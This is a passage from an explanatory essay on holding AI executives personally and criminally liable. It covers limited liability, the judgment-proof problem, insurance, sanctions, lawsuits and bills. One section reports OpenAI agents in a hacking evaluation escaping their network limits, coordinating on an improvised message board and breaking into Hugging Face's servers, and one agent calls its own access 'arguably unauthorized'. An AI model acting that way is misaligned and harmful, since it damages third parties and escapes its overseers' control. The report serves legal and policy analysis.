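# Personal and criminal liability for AI executives

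## How limited liability leaves AI risk with the public

Under proposals for personal liability, the people who run an AI company could lose their money, their right to hold office or their freedom over the dangers it creates. Ordinarily, the company owes any damages or fine, and its managers owe nothing unless a separate rule makes them liable. Lawyers call this entity liability. The proposals include safety certificates that an officer signs under oath, rules that put a named manager in charge of each hazard, criminal offences, and stricter duties for directors. They mainly concern the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models.

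The argument for personal and criminal liability starts from limited liability, a rule much older than AI. Under this rule, shareholders lose at most what they invested when their company cannot pay for the harm it has done. Someone who puts $10,000 into a chemical company can lose the $10,000 if the company poisons a river, but the people downstream cannot take her house. The rule is useful because it lets people invest in companies they could never supervise and spread their savings over many of them, but it does not reduce the harm. Whatever the company cannot pay stays with the victims, or with taxpayers if the state steps in. Externalized risk is the expected harm that falls on outsiders rather than on those who chose to run the risk.

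### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyses how parties behave when they cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. He calls such parties judgment-proof. People sometimes use the term only for those with no assets, but Shavell's definition also covers a very rich company that could cause more harm than it could pay for.

In his example, an injurer with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 as he would one that costs them $30,000, because he loses the same amount either way. More generally, let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. An injurer with assets y, smaller than h, minimises x + p(x)y instead. He bears the full cost of each extra precaution but gets only a fraction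 y/h of its benefit, so he takes too little care.

Someone who could cause more harm than he can pay for may also take up an activity he should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such a person also has little reason to insure. If a man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of his premium would go toward losses he would not otherwise have to pay.

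The severity of this problem depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer owes damages for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it owes them only if it took less than reasonable care. When an injurer can't pay for all the harm, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to be careful, because reasonable care removes the liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. Shavell showed that some of these injurers will therefore still take proper care under negligence, but if their assets fall far enough short of the harm, they won't under either rule.

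### A release that should wait

Suppose an AI company can pay at most $100bn in damages. Releasing its new model now carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe that does $1,000bn of harm. A few more months of safety work would cost the company $6bn and cut the chance to 1%. That would reduce the expected harm by $10bn, so the delay is worthwhile for the public. But it would reduce the company's expected payout by only $1bn, so the company releases the model now.

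The figures are invented and the result leans on assumptions. The company is risk-neutral, meaning that it counts a 1% chance of losing $100bn as a cost of $1bn. Liability is strict, and the victims can prove that the model caused the harm. There is no insurance. Nobody at the company gives any weight to the harm itself, or to their own chance of being among the victims. The delay costs society no more than it costs the company. (If the $6bn came out of the $100bn, the company would have only $94bn left to lose, which makes delay $60m cheaper and changes nothing.)

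This result depends mostly on one further assumption, that the owners can lose only $100bn. In a collapse, shareholders lose the market value of their shares, which may be far more than a liquidator could pay victims. With $600bn at stake, the company would be indifferent between waiting and going ahead, and with more than that it would wait. Under a negligence rule that required the delay, the break-even point would fall to $300bn, because a company that waited would not be liable and so would remove the whole 2% exposure. A very valuable company may therefore take precautions against a harm it could never pay for, provided its shareholders expect the accident to ruin them.

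Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. Victims may also struggle to link a harm to a particular model. They conclude that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, cannot give a company a financial reason to guard against damages larger than its capitalization.

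Toxic waste offers a fairly clean test of whether companies respond to the gap. The US Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge clean-up costs to the "owners or operators" of a polluted site. If the operator was a bankrupt subsidiary, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the agency could charge the parent company. Courts in seven circuits, or regions of the federal court system, asked whether the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. The others held the parent liable only where ordinary company law would pierce the corporate veil, that is, ignore the separation between a company and its owner because of fraud or similar abuse. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents with plants in the seven circuits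 a protection that parents elsewhere already had.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of plants before and after the ruling, using the agency's 1994–2003 records for plants owned by 6,953 parent corporations. They compared each plant with plants of the same parent and plants that handled the same chemicals, so a bad year for one company or one chemical should not drive the result. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants did. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modified equipment, by 15–17%. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, which suggests the plants made the same goods with less care. The increase in waste came mostly from subsidiaries close to insolvency, as the theory predicts,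 since a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

The study relies on plants' own emissions reports, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution. Plants in the seven circuits were already doing more to prevent pollution before 1998, which fits the theory but means the groups differed at the start. Other waste laws stayed in force, so the 5–9% figure may understate the effect of limited liability where nothing else restrains a company. The study applies most closely to AI laboratories owned by a rich parent company, whose wealth should reassure the public only if victims can claim compensation from it.

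A legal change in the other direction gives some support. After a 2008 court decision made creditors of some near-bankrupt companies bear the cost of certain pollutants, those companies polluted less, according to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022). Both studies concern owners and lenders, whereas the studies of bankers' liability concern individuals. Akey and Appel did find, however, that the extra pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price.

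### Making the company pay more

If the company bears too little of the harm, the obvious fix is to make it bear more, and there are three main ways to try.

Strict liability has the most active supporters. In the United States, AI developers already face negligence suits by default. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to lengthen the list. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, contains model legislation that would extend strict liability to AI developers by statute. A developer would be strictly liable when its frontier model causes 100 or more deaths, 500 or more serious injuries, $1bn or more in property damage, or significant disruption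 of critical infrastructure. The rule would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that releases its model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run the model, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by later versions.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, also argues that developers need the threat of liability to give them a reason to worry about extreme risks (reported in PPC Land, 2026). Strict liability has an advantage over negligence because victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory whose records they cannot see, and the developer would pay for harm that remains after it has taken every reasonable precaution. It would be fully effective for damage between $1bn, where the model bill starts,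 and $100bn, the most the imaginary company can pay.

Strict liability does not deter a company from risking damages beyond what it can pay, which is $100bn in the worked example. The company in that example is already strictly liable and still releases its model. The model bill partly addresses this by making all the frontier developers in a chain jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the full amount from any one of them and leave the developers to settle shares among themselves. This gives victims more assets to claim against when one developer has built on another's model. But the bill exempts deployers and infrastructure providers, even when they are richer than the developer.

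Compulsory insurance would cover damages the company could not pay itself. If the law required the company to insure the full $1,000bn, and insurers charged exactly the expected loss, cover would cost $20bn for an immediate release and $10bn for a delayed one. Waiting would cost $6bn but save $10bn in premiums, so the company would wait. By the same arithmetic, any requirement above $600bn, counting the company's own assets, would be enough.

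Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the company has done the safety work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined what happens when insurers cannot observe care. The premium is then the same whether the insured is careful or careless, and cover weakens the incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for part of any accident. Paying the premium also reduces care. Someone with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for a policy that would still leave him bankrupt after a bad accident has only $170,000 left to lose, so he will take less care. A fully insured AI company whose insurer could not judge its safety work would gain nothing by waiting, whereas the uninsured company had $1bn to gain.

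Much depends on whether insurers could learn to judge AI risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, cited by PPC Land, thinks an insurance requirement would push them to try. The usual precedent is nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to insurance pools that the big nuclear companies jointly fund. The pools paid out roughly $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the Act also caps the industry's liability at the insurance available, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues observe in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that capping what operators owe does not limit the damage. Weil adds that nuclear regulators know fairly well what prevents a meltdown, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge about AI. Insurers also have limited liability, so a $1,000bn policy is worth only what the insurer could pay.

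The third way is a capital rule that bars companies from running the activity without a minimum amount of assets. It keeps out the operators who would take the least care. It also keeps out some who should go ahead because the value of their activity exceeds the expected harm, even though they could never pay for the worst case. In Shavell's 1986 example, a chemical plant's worst accident might cost several million dollars, but its expected losses are about $100,000. A $2 million requirement would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000. For this reason, the best requirement in his 2005 model is always lower than the full harm. In the AI example, the requirement would have to be about $600bn to change the decision, and the company would have to keep the money where a court could reach it.

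Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on a company's ability to pay for harm, since a regulator can order a delay. Shavell cautioned that a regulator has to know what to order. He also noted that a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the harm it may still cause, so it may enter a dangerous business too readily.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill known as SB 3444, would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm means death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1bn in property damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol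 and follow it before release, and publish a report on its safety tests. A developer could skip both for a model that it reasonably expects to be no more dangerous than one it has already evaluated.

OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law does not typically consider the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. In the worked example, the company would pay no damages for a merely negligent release, so it would also lose its $1bn incentive to wait.

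The bill has not become law. Its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to survive into a final version. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) gives the last official action as 22 May 2026, when the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee without a recorded vote. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracker, still listed it in committee in July. Illinois legislators passed a different measure that spring, with AI companies' support. It requires major developers to disclose risks, report safety incidents and submit to annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker said he intended to sign it, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026).

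### The executive's own sum

The last remedy on Shavell's 1986 list is criminal punishment, which can reach the people in a company. Someone who would not take care when only their assets are at stake might do so for fear of prison. Shavell added that punishment is expensive for society, which makes it less useful.

If one executive owned 2% of the imaginary company and decided whether it released, delay would cost him $120m (2% of $6bn) and save him $20m (2% of the $1bn the company saves). Releasing now would therefore be worth $100m to him. If the law also let victims take his private fortune of $5bn, held apart from his shares, delay would be worth another $50m to him, because it would cut his chance of losing that fortune by one percentage point. He would still be $50m better off releasing. Like the company, he is judgment-proof, because his $5bn would cover only 0.5% of the $1,000bn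 of harm.

The sanction needed to change his mind depends on when it applies. A harm-triggered sanction applies only after damage occurs, while a conduct-triggered one punishes a breach, such as releasing without a legally required safety test, whether or not damage follows. The table shows how large each must be to outweigh his $100m.

| When the sanction applies | How far delay lowers his chance of it | What it must be worth to him |
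|---|---|---|
| After a catastrophe, whatever he did | 1 percentage point | $10bn |
| After a catastrophe, if he did not delay | 2 percentage points | $5bn |
| On release without the delay, with one breach in five detected | 20 percentage points | $500m |

The harm-triggered figures assume certain conviction. If prosecutors would succeed only half the time, the sanction has to be worth twice as much, $20bn or $10bn. Nobody can collect $10bn from a man with $5bn and some worthless shares, so the sanction has to rely on prison. A prison sentence is worth $10bn to him if he would want $100m to accept one more percentage point's chance of it. That seems possible for a very long sentence but doubtful for two years. In the middle row, losing his whole fortune would be just enough to make him indifferent, but only if conviction is certain and nobody else pays. Sanctions imposed after the fact also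 cannot deter a harm that nobody survives.

A sanction triggered by conduct can be one-twentieth the size of the one in the first row because it does not depend on a rare event occurring. This executive could pay a $500m fine, and a lifetime ban from the industry might be an equivalent penalty. But someone has to specify the required precautions in advance and check for breaches. If detection falls from one breach in five to one in fifty, the sanction must rise to the equivalent of $5bn.

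### Punishing the manager as well as the company

Long before AI, legal economists asked when the law should hold managers liable if it already holds their company liable. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) separate the question of how to divide liability between a company and its agents from the question of how to structure the company's own share. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) model the division in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*. In their model, a company that must pay for all the harm already has enough reason to discipline careless employees. Public punishment helps only where the state can impose a heavier penalty on an employee than the employer can.

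Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an accident that would cost $500,000. Its chance is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if he takes care, which costs him $2,000. The worst the company can do to him is withhold his pay, about $32,000. Carelessness raises his chance of losing it by three percentage points, an expected cost of about $1,000, so he doesn't take care. If the state can also fine him $100,000 after an accident, the expected cost of carelessness rises to about $4,000 and he takes care. The company has to pay him more to accept the risk of the fine, but it saves money overall because its accidents fall by three-quarters. They therefore conclude that companies should welcome such fines.

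They also argue that the company should be strictly liable, so that the price of its product reflects the harm it does, while employees should be punished only if they fell short of a standard of care. The chance to escape punishment completely gives employees a strong reason to take care, and if everyone meets the standard, the state can threaten prison without having to use it. Their main reservation is that if courts sometimes convict careful people, managers will take excessive precautions or abandon worthwhile projects.

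Half of this model fits an AI executive well. Dismissal and lost pay are tiny compared with a harm of $1,000bn, while the state can imprison him. The other half doesn't fit, because Polinsky and Shavell's company pays for all the harm it causes. It raises the employee's pay to cover his risk of punishment, but still wants him to be careful. The owners of a company that can pay only a tenth of the harm want the release to go ahead. In the example, releasing now is worth $5bn to all the shareholders together, and $4.9bn of that belongs to people other than the executive. If a sanction triggered by his conduct makes the decision $100m worse for him, they can raise his pay by $100m and still keep almost all of their gain. To prevent this by size alone, the sanction would have to rise from $500m to $25bn.

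This weakens the case for personal fines more than the case for prison, though a large enough bonus can also compensate an executive for some risk of prison. Such a bonus would be hard to justify to a jury. But the owners may not need to offer one, because companies already buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays many of the legal costs and damages that their managers incur.

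## What AI executives already answer for in law

Companies buy liability insurance for their managers because limited liability protects shareholders, not managers. A manager who injures someone through his own wrongdoing is personally liable for damages, even if he was at work and acting for the company's benefit. The company is usually liable too.

Suppose a manager at a haulage company knows that a truck has failed its brake inspection and orders a driver to take it out anyway. If the truck hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company, the driver and the manager. The manager's order was a tort, and courts in the United States and England generally hold company officers liable for torts they commit or direct. The chief executive, who had never heard of the truck, is not liable merely because he runs the company. To hold him liable, the cyclist would have to show that he did something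 wrong himself, such as telling his managers to ignore failed inspections.

Officers can be criminally liable in similar ways, but prosecutors must prove more. An officer is guilty of a crime he commits, orders or helps someone else commit. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must also prove mens rea, the guilty state of mind, which may be intention, knowledge or recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway). An accomplice must usually have known what the other person was going to do and meant to help. A few offences, mostly involving regulated goods such as food and medicines, require no knowledge. An executive who orders an AI agent to hack a competitor can't blame the software, because he intended the break-in and caused it. Cases in which nobody gave the order are harder to decide.

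AI executives are already being sued personally. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). In October, Texas brought a similar claim against both under its consumer-protection law (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Music publishers sued Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. On 4 November a federal judge dismissed their claims but allowed them to amend (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026). To win against a chief executive as well as the company, a plaintiff has to connect the executive personally with the wrong, which is easier with a misleading public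 statement than with an engineer's mistake.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and the agents searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

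Legally, much depends on what people at OpenAI knew and decided beforehand. OpenAI gives its account in a technical report, also published in August. It ran the test with some safeguards off to see the models' full ability, and relied on cutting the agents off from the internet. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to the hacking test. They saw that agents were using an internal service to move through the network, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that this service had a serious security breach. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July after some repairs.

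The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the message board and its significance, but concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, another AI company, and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These losses are serious for the companies but tiny compared with the $1,000bn catastrophe in the worked example.

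An independent account of the attack covers only part of what happened. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out May and June, when people first saw the warning signs. The public still relies largely on OpenAI's word about what managers knew before the attack.

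Hugging Face did not sue. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that it partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Slabe adds that the two may have settled any losses privately.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, went to court instead, suing OpenAI on 29 September. It asked for an order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and claimed it had been harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating the public about the attack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports both positions. LASST's claim of harm is rather indirect, and Hugging Face would have had a much more obvious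 one.

Public authorities have more power to obtain the documents. In August, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation that names Altman as well as his company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards and misled the public (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found.

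### Hacking without a human hacker

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors could have charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. Les Leopold, who runs the Labor Institute, writes in Common Dreams that the Act prohibits intentional or knowing access to a protected computer without authorisation, and that its penalties range from one to twenty years in prison. Even the Act's offences for reckless damage require intentional access.

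The agents' access was plainly unauthorised. One of them reasoned, during the attack, that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized". But software isn't a legal person and can't be charged with a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that a human intended the access. The people who ran the test meant to measure their models. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June knew that agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's network, but that is different from intending them to enter another company's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew it was testing a dangerous product without proper oversight. That may be enough for his civil claims, but a hacking charge requires someone who meant to get into Hugging Face's computers.

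The answer would change if someone in charge had known about the break-in while it was happening. If an executive had learned on 12 July that the agents were inside Hugging Face and left them there because the results were interesting, he would be at real risk of prosecution. A prosecutor could also try to show that he had suspected the break-in and deliberately avoided finding out, which US courts can treat as knowledge. But an executive whose staff never told him is safe from this charge, which gives people in charge of dangerous experiments a reason to prefer not being told.

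Charging the company doesn't avoid the problem. Under respondeat superior, US courts hold a company guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law holds a company liable for crimes a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. As Slabe explains, both rules require a human with a guilty mind, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager. Some US courts have let prosecutors add together what several employees knew. The observations in May, the alert in June and the breach in July might together show that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping their limits, but they wouldn't show that anyone intended an attack on Hugging Face.

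Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, has proposed changing the attribution rule so that courts would treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own, much as they do an employee's, if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. LASST makes the related argument in its civil suit that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted by Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

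Slabe calls Diamantis's idea elegant but has two main objections. The idea would make a company guilty however good its safeguards were, and a pattern of conduct may be difficult and expensive to prove. He would rather create an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, with a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions.

Either change would make it easier to convict OpenAI but not Altman, because a court that attributes an agent's conduct to the company does not attribute it to the person who runs the company.

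In a 2019 article that Samiul Huq discusses for the Society for Computers and Law, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch propose a way to hold individuals criminally liable. Companies would designate "Responsible Persons" with duties set by statute, and those people would commit a crime if they breached the duties negligently or recklessly. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the hack. In the Hugging Face case, the duty might have been to make sure that nobody restarted the tests on 7 July until the company understood how its agents had been escaping.

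### Negligence and the autonomy defence

A negligence claim doesn't require a guilty mind. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and caused it a loss as a result. It would have plenty of evidence to cite on reasonable care, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability with safeguards off and had already seen agents reach the internet without permission. Recovering its losses might be harder, because American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial harm, and some of the costs of a data breach may count as purely financial.

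California's AB 316 removes a defence that OpenAI might otherwise have tried. A person or company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Leopold calls this an important precedent but notes that the law preserves defences about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, though that argument would be weaker after May than before it. AB 316 applies only to civil cases, so it can't make up for a lack of intent in a prosecution.

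An executive's own negligence would be harder to establish than the company's. On-call staff advised that the test could continue on 27 June. They were closest to the mistake, so they may be the easiest people to accuse of it, but they could not pay for a large loss and did not set the company's priorities. Altman would be liable only if he had personally directed the unsafe arrangement or neglected a duty that he himself owed. He might be liable, for example, if he had heard about the escapes and refused to let his staff delay the test. OpenAI wrote in its summary that "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations", and personal liability would depend heavily on who made that decision.

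### The English view that existing law is enough

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on harm from AI that nobody caused deliberately. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing law can generally deal with such harm.

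In the taskforce's view, an AI system can't be liable, so courts must look for the person or company responsible. Contracts will settle most disputes, because companies that supply and use AI usually agree in advance who bears which risk. People without a contract will mainly have to rely on negligence. Strict product liability helps them less, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers a smart fridge but not AI software supplied on its own. If Hugging Face sued in England over a loss that no contract covered, the court would ask, as in other negligence cases, whether OpenAI had tested adequately, kept proper safeguards and monitored the risk.

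The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, accepts that autonomous systems may create liability gaps. Huq describes two of its examples. In one, a robot injures a child even though its developer took every reasonable precaution, so the developer is not negligent. In the other, an AI system makes false statements to investors without any employee knowing, and the company may escape conviction because nobody had the knowledge or recklessness the offence requires.

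The Commission does not treat either gap as enough to justify reform. The law has never imposed liability for every harmful outcome, and the Commission thinks the important question is whether a gap is unacceptable given the purposes of civil and criminal liability. The investor example is close to the Hugging Face case. The robot example is less close because OpenAI had warnings that its precautions were failing. Someone who thinks criminal law should stop managers from running careless tests will find that gap less acceptable than someone who mainly wants victims to be compensated.

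### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is trying to find out how far existing criminal law reaches. On 21 April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, expanding an earlier inquiry, over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Investigators say ChatGPT answered the accused gunman's questions about guns, ammunition, and when and where he could find the most people. Uthmeier told reporters that if a person had given those answers, his prosecutors would be charging that person with murder, but he acknowledged that prosecuting OpenAI would be "uncharted territory" (Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026)). His first subpoenas asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats and on reporting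 crimes to the police (Gandhi, *OpenAI to face criminal investigation*).

Unlike the Hugging Face case, this one has a human suspect accused of the crime itself, but prosecutors lack a human accomplice. ChatGPT's answers may have helped the gunman, but an executive who had never seen the conversation can't have meant to help him. A charge based on recklessness might be easier to bring if executives knew that ChatGPT gave people this kind of help and chose not to change it. In September Uthmeier said that investigators were examining what executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour, what they intended by certain designs, and how involved they were in the conduct that allegedly contributed to crimes (FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026)).

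At the same news conference, on 8 September, he proposed legislation covering companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that is involved in a crime. Prosecutors could seek fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and sometimes suspension of the business. The Capitolist reported that his office had not released the full text or specified what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. Without those details, it is hard to tell how much the bill would change. It would add little to present law if it required a manager to have known of the crime, but would punish careful companies along with careless ones if it required no fault.

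Executives would also bear only part of a fine on their company. A $1bn corporate fine would cost the executive in the worked example only $20m through his 2% stake, less than the $100m he gains by releasing immediately. Suspending the business might worry him more.

The proposal was at an early stage in September and needs the legislature's approval. Later that month Uthmeier made a new filing in the June lawsuit, seeking to prevent OpenAI from developing AI (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, also announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by AI agents. The investigation may not lead to charges, according to *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa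 based on Reuters reporting.

### The case for prosecuting executives

The economist Dean Baker calls criminal liability "the simplest route" in Common Dreams. He argues that AI executives know their product may be very dangerous and choose to put other people at risk for money, and that they will take more care if a disaster could put them in prison. He doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or prosecute its makers, so he looks to the states. He has fairly ordinary disasters in mind, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls and causing fatal crashes, or falsifying the results of a drug trial.

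Baker compares releasing or testing AI without safeguards to drunk driving. The comparison is a good one, but it weakens his claim that "we do already have laws" for these harms. A drunk driver commits an offence as soon as he drives, whether or not he hits anyone, and the police can measure how much he has drunk. There is no general offence of testing an AI model without adequate safeguards, and no agreed limit for a prosecutor to apply. The analogy therefore better supports a new offence based on conduct, regardless of harm, than prosecutions under existing laws. Leopold, who is more willing to change the statutes, wants prosecutors to test the hacking law in federal court now and legislators to amend it wherever it lets companies and the people who run them escape liability because a machine did the act.

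Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and discloses that he now holds investments in Anthropic, xAI and other AI companies. In his October essay, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing personally, and that a corporate penalty is "just another line item". He writes that his own exposure at Nutrafol kept him awake at night, and he thinks that was a good thing. Personal liability makes a manager worry about what a safety checklist doesn't tell him to test.

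Tsetis wants consequences only for leaders who know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, who underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. His evidence is mostly his own experience with a supplement company, which is much simpler to supervise than an AI laboratory. He also expects personal liability to make problems reach leaders sooner, but that would depend on the rule. If leaders answered only for risks they knew about, some would prefer not to hear about them. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the July incident would not have been liable under that rule.

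People who think existing law is enough can argue that Tsetis overstates the gap. Altman already faces two state lawsuits personally, and any executive who directs a wrong is already liable for it. On compensation, their case is reasonable for harm about the size of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI could probably pay. It is much weaker for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. On punishment, current law covers an executive who orders a break-in or knowingly lets one continue, but it may not cover an executive who runs a careless laboratory and never hears about the warnings.

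Existing law can also cover an executive who lies about safety, even if software did the dangerous act, because the lie is the executive's own act. A prosecutor mainly has to prove that the executive knew the statement was false and that the law prohibits the lie. Tsetis notes that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be personally responsible. But companies have to report their revenue, whereas much of what AI companies publish about safety is voluntary, so a cautious executive can often avoid the risk by leaving out awkward facts.

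## Certifying safety under penalty of perjury

One way to stop executives from staying silent about safety is to require an officer to certify in writing that the company has met certain duties. The law punishes the officer for knowingly making a false statement, and the officer can't later claim that someone else was responsible for it.

In 2024, California came close to requiring companies that develop frontier models to vouch for their safety work under penalty of perjury. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. The legislature dropped the perjury clause in August, and the governor vetoed the rest of the bill in September.

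### Six months of drafts

The March draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and models likely to perform about as well. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of that draft, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". If it could, it had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and explain its reasons. If it couldn't, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, and certify each year that it had done all this.

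The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 8 April, set a high standard for the determination. A developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500m of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow for what outside experts could make the model do by modifying it after training.

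In that draft, the words "under penalty of perjury" applied only to the certificate a developer filed before training. The annual certificate had to be "signed by the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". A later April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), added the same words about perjury to the annual certificate. It also renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption", because a developer that qualified was exempt from most of the bill's duties.

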